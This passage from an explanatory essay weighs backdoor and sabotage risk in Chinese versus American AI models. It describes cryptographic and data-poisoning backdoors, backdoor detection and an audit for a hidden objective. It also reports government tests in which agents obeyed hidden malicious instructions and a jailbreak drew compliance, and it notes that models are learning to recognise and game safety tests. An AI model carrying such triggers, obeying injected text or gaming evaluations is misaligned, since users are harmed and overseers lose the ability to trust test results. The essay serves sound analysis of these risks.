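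This is a "nobody but us" backdoor, backed by the same kind of mathematics as Dual_EC. Someone who intercepts a doctored application still can't make a new one, whereas a trigger phrase works for anyone who learns it. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed that this backdoor can survive further training by the customer.

The guarantee applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers, as is true of everyone who uses a hosted model. An inspector with the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. But a stronger result shows that a dishonest trainer can follow the normal procedure on the normal data and tamper only with the random numbers at the start. Nobody can then efficiently tell the tampered model from an honest one, even with the weights and all the training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers think.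 This proof covers only two simple kinds of model, not the networks behind chatbots.

A buyer could defeat this method by supplying the starting random numbers and demanding proof that the developer used them. Juniper could similarly have removed suspicion from Q by deriving it from a public phrase. The buyer's check would be enormously expensive for a large language model and would require the training data. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* found that DeepSeek had only partly disclosed its data sources. The leading American developers also keep most of theirs secret.

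### Planting and recovering triggers

Cruder triggers are easy to plant. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on over 20 times as much text. Producing gibberish is far simpler than subtle sabotage, but developers in both countries train on text from the public web, so an outsider might be able to poison a model without the developer's help. An American model could then carry a trigger planted by a Chinese actor, and a Chinese model could carry one planted by an American.

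Poisoning has a weakness that the signature method avoids. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a saboteur who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark some inputs as triggers and the rest as ordinary. If the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from those examples, so can a defender who has as many examples and repeats the training. The saboteur can't get around this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because the model couldn't learn it either.

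Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The result applies only if the defender has many examples that set off the trigger, and a buyer who doesn't know the trigger will have none. It also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or rigs the random numbers. So it is more reassuring about outsiders who poison a dataset than about a developer working with an intelligence agency.

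Backdoor detection works better for people who have the weights. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that their scanner had found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models they had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner works because poisoned models tend to memorise and leak their poisoned examples. It needs the weights, so customers can't run it on a hosted model.

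In a March 2025 Anthropic experiment, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that the company had trained into a model. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only send prompts failed. Buyers can therefore inspect a Chinese open-weight model more thoroughly than an American hosted one, though finding nothing wouldn't rule out a well-made backdoor in either.

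### What the American government's tests measured

In September 2025 CAISI, the government's testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four from American developers. Some of the tests were of agents, which are models that use tools such as email to carry out tasks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, that DeepSeek model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

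These weaknesses are serious, but any criminal who finds them can exploit them, so an agency that wanted exclusive access to foreign companies would gain little from them.

Security weaknesses also don't seem to be inherent to Chinese models. In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reported that the best of 31 public hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model was still easier to hijack than the hosted American models when CAISI tailored attacks to each one, and it never refused in ten tests asking it to build tools for exploiting software flaws. But its improvement over DeepSeek's 2025 models suggests that their vulnerability to hijacking was mostly due to poor engineering.

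None of the published results includes a search for hidden triggers. CAISI (2026) measured the ability and cost of a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, could hack. The House Homeland Security Committee warned in November that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. That may be true, and the same tests would also miss a trigger in an American model.

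The GLM-5.2 results also apply only to downloaded weights. CAISI ran the model on its own servers and cautioned that the company's hosted service might behave differently.

### Censorship in Chinese and English

Political censorship is the best-established difference between the two countries' models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI found inaccurate Communist Party narratives in 5% of DeepSeek V3.1's answers in English and 12% in Chinese. The rate for American models was 2 to 3%. Using a later, larger set of questions, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

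Other researchers found the same dependence on language. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), human reviewers judged 128 Chinese-language answers to politically sensitive questions from four models. They found propaganda framing in 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek-R1. A buyer who tests a model only in English could miss most of this framing.

A model's answers can also depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on sensitive Chinese topics to eight models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from the other models' answers, but the answers from a version hosted by Amazon did not.

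The same researchers asked 100 questions about sensitive American topics, and no model stood out. This is mildly reassuring about American models, but most of the models in the comparison baseline were Western, so the method would not reveal an American bias that they all shared.

### Less secure code for Tibet

CrowdStrike, an American security company, produced the study that people most often cite as evidence of sabotage. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the company gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied a description of the customer that had no bearing on the work. It tried 121 descriptions and repeated every task five times with each one, for a total of 30,250 requests. Another AI model graded the code. In a sample of 85 programs, that model agreed with a human 91% of the time about whether the code was vulnerable.

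With no description of the customer, 19% of the programs had severe flaws, compared with 27.2% when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each description produced 250 programs, so the number with severe flaws rose from about 48 to 68. With 120 descriptions compared against the baseline, one or two gaps that wide could arise by chance. CrowdStrike did report statistically significant effects for several terms, including Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. But Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected the company of picking its worst result, because it gave no rates for most of the other descriptions.

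DeepSeek-R1's refusals are harder to explain away. The model declined to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, often after drafting a detailed plan for the code. CrowdStrike ran the raw weights with no outside filter, so the refusals had to come from the weights themselves. A popular open-weight model therefore did contain a political trigger, although it produced a refusal that users could see.

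*DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), from the hawkish Washington think tank FDD, raised the possibility that the insecure code was deliberate. CrowdStrike thought this unlikely and suggested that training the model to follow the party line had taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, which then affected the code it wrote. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models and call them emergent misalignment. An accident also fits the numbers better. A saboteur would gain little from a trigger that leaves more than 70% of the programs without severe flaws and often draws attention by making the model refuse.

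American models have had less of this kind of testing. CrowdStrike ran the same tests on Western models and wrote that they almost always produced code for Falun Gong, but it didn't publish their flaw rates for prompts with political descriptions. For prompts without them, Uren gives one Western model's flaw rate as 16%, close to DeepSeek's 19%. CrowdStrike's list also didn't include customers Washington might want to harm, apart from the Islamic State. A fair counterpart would test American models on code for an Iranian utility, a Russian bank or Huawei.

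American developers' models can also give politically distorted answers. In November 2025, answers from xAI's Grok rated Elon Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren used the example to argue that imposing an ideology on a model has unpredictable effects, whoever does it.

People often treat evidence of censorship or weak security as evidence of sabotage. The table keeps them apart.

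| | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Censorship or political slant | Strong evidence, especially in Chinese | Little found in comparisons with mostly Western models; Grok flattered its owner |
| Weak security | Strong evidence for DeepSeek in 2025; mixed results for GLM-5.2 in 2026 | Failed less often in the same tests |
| Deliberate sabotage | None proved | None proved |

CIS's *DeepSeek* describes one apparent exception, in which researchers found what looked like an intentionally hidden backdoor on DeepSeek's website, with links to servers and companies that the Chinese government controls. The code was on the login page of the hosted service, so people who run the downloaded weights are not exposed to it.

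### The case for trusting American models more

Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen behind the House report, distrust Chinese models because the developers of those models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted" when he announced the DeepSeek results. On this view, American developers deserve more trust because they can fight the government in court and because their employees and the press can expose wrongdoing.

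The argument for being less suspicious of American models is strongest for Americans using hosted models, since most of the legal safeguards protect them. American law protects foreigners much less. They still benefit from the chance that sabotage would be exposed, since an American developer would have to hide it from researchers who have already signed public letters against their government's demands.

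Buyers of open-weight models worry about sabotage during training, and American legal limits did little to prevent sabotage in the earlier cases. Lutnick's evidence doesn't establish a greater risk of sabotage in Chinese models either, since it shows only that DeepSeek was easier to hijack and more censored.

### The case for equal suspicion

India's finance ministry treated American and Chinese models alike when it kept both ChatGPT and DeepSeek off office computers. The Chinese journal Wenhua Zongheng gave part of an argument for doing so in its introduction to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), published on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. The journal's editors wrote that the world's dependence on American software, payments and satellites lets Washington use them as weapons, and cited the limits on Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine.

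The American record partly supports the view that American models deserve as much suspicion as Chinese ones. It shows that Washington will exploit a trusted supplier, even against friendly governments, so American origin doesn't guarantee that a model is free of backdoors. But past sabotage of cipher machines and standards doesn't show that AI models are equally likely to be sabotaged in both countries. The Russian example concerns cut-offs, which don't threaten downloaded weights.

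The Indian rule makes good sense for hosted models in an office that handles confidential papers, because either company could receive a secret demand without the ministry learning of it. The rule does not address which weights to run on the ministry's own servers.

### Whose adversary is the user?

Uren took the CrowdStrike study to mean that DeepSeek's users should be fine if they don't mention Tibet or other topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. He was half joking, but it makes sense that the danger depends on who the user is. Crypto AG's owners applied the same principle when they sold some countries secure machines and sold others machines with encryption the owners could break.

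A buyer can compare the risks more precisely by calculating the expected loss, which is the chance of tampering multiplied by the harm it would do. **Every figure in this example is invented.** Suppose there is a 1% chance that Washington has tampered with an American model and a 2% chance that Beijing has tampered with a Chinese one, and the buyer scores harm from 0 to 100.

| User | Harm from American tampering | Harm from Chinese tampering | Expected loss, American model | Expected loss, Chinese model |
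|---|---|---|---|---|
| American defence contractor | 1 | 100 | 0.01 | 2 |
| German ministry | 30 | 60 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Firm under American sanctions | 80 | 30 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The American model is the safer choice for the contractor and the ministry, but the sanctioned firm is safer with the Chinese model, even though that model is twice as likely to be tampered with.

The two models break even when

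chance of Chinese tampering ÷ chance of American tampering = harm from American tampering ÷ harm from Chinese tampering.

For the sanctioned firm, the right-hand side is 80 ÷ 30, or about 2.67. If the American model's chance of tampering is still 1%, the Chinese model is the better choice only while its own chance is below about 2.67%. At 3%, the Chinese model's expected loss is 0.9, compared with 0.8 for the American model.

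The German ministry breaks even at a ratio of 0.5, so if the Chinese chance is 2%, the Chinese model is safer only if the American chance exceeds 4%. At 5%, the loss would be 1.5 for the American model and 1.2 for the Chinese one. The contractor's ranking cannot reverse while the Chinese chance stays at 2%, because the American chance would have to exceed 200%.

The risks of hosted and open-weight models should be estimated separately. A government may be much more likely to read a hosted model's prompts than to have sabotaged any model's weights, and the two harms differ. The risk of losing access applies only to hosted models. Most ordinary businesses should also include the risk from criminals, who are more likely than either government to attack an online shop. For these businesses, a model that is easy to hijack may be the bigger danger.

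The weakness of this approach is that users can misjudge which governments might target them. Italy and Belgium lost their place on the list of countries that received secure Crypto AG machines, and Brazil's state oil company probably didn't think of itself as an American intelligence target. A small supplier to a defence contractor may be a target because of its customer. A vulnerability like the one in Juniper's firewalls exposes every buyer, regardless of whom its makers meant to target.

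### Testing and isolation instead of origin

CrowdStrike advised companies to test a model thoroughly in the setting where they plan to use it, and not to rely on general benchmarks. American officials have taken a similar approach to Chinese equipment. In 2019 Sue Gordon, then the second most senior US intelligence official, said of 5G mobile networks that "you have to presume a dirty network".

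Some American companies already isolate Chinese models to a degree. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The House committees accepted that hosting them this way greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Smalley reported that they still wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

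To apply a rule based on origin, buyers also need to know where a model came from. Anysphere, the company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The committees want suppliers to list the models inside their products, which would help buyers whether or not they care about origin.

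Testing can miss a backdoor, though, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it, and models can increasingly tell when someone is testing them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising a test to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Isolation is more dependable, but only for weights on the user's own machines. A server with no internet connection can't send prompts to Beijing or Washington, whatever the model has learned to do. But isolation doesn't stop an employee from copying insecure code that the model wrote and installing it elsewhere, so the code needs an independent check. The same model, or a close relative of it, could fail as a check, as a second computer infected with fast16 did. A model from a rival country is a better reviewer, because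 a saboteur would probably have to tamper with both models.

In the invented example, the German ministry faces an expected loss of 0.3 from the American model and 1.2 from the Chinese one. If the American model is hosted and the Chinese one has open weights, the ministry could run the Chinese model in isolation and check its output. The Chinese model would then be safer if these precautions cut the harm from tampering from 60 to below 15, since 2% of 15 is 0.3. Cutting the harm by three-quarters is plausible for summarising documents, but much less so for writing software that controls a power grid.

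Isolating an American open-weight model would be better still, if one were good enough for the ministry's work. If the ministry uses a hosted model from either country, it can't keep its prompts from the operator. It can only limit what it sends, restrict what the model may do, and keep another supplier ready.
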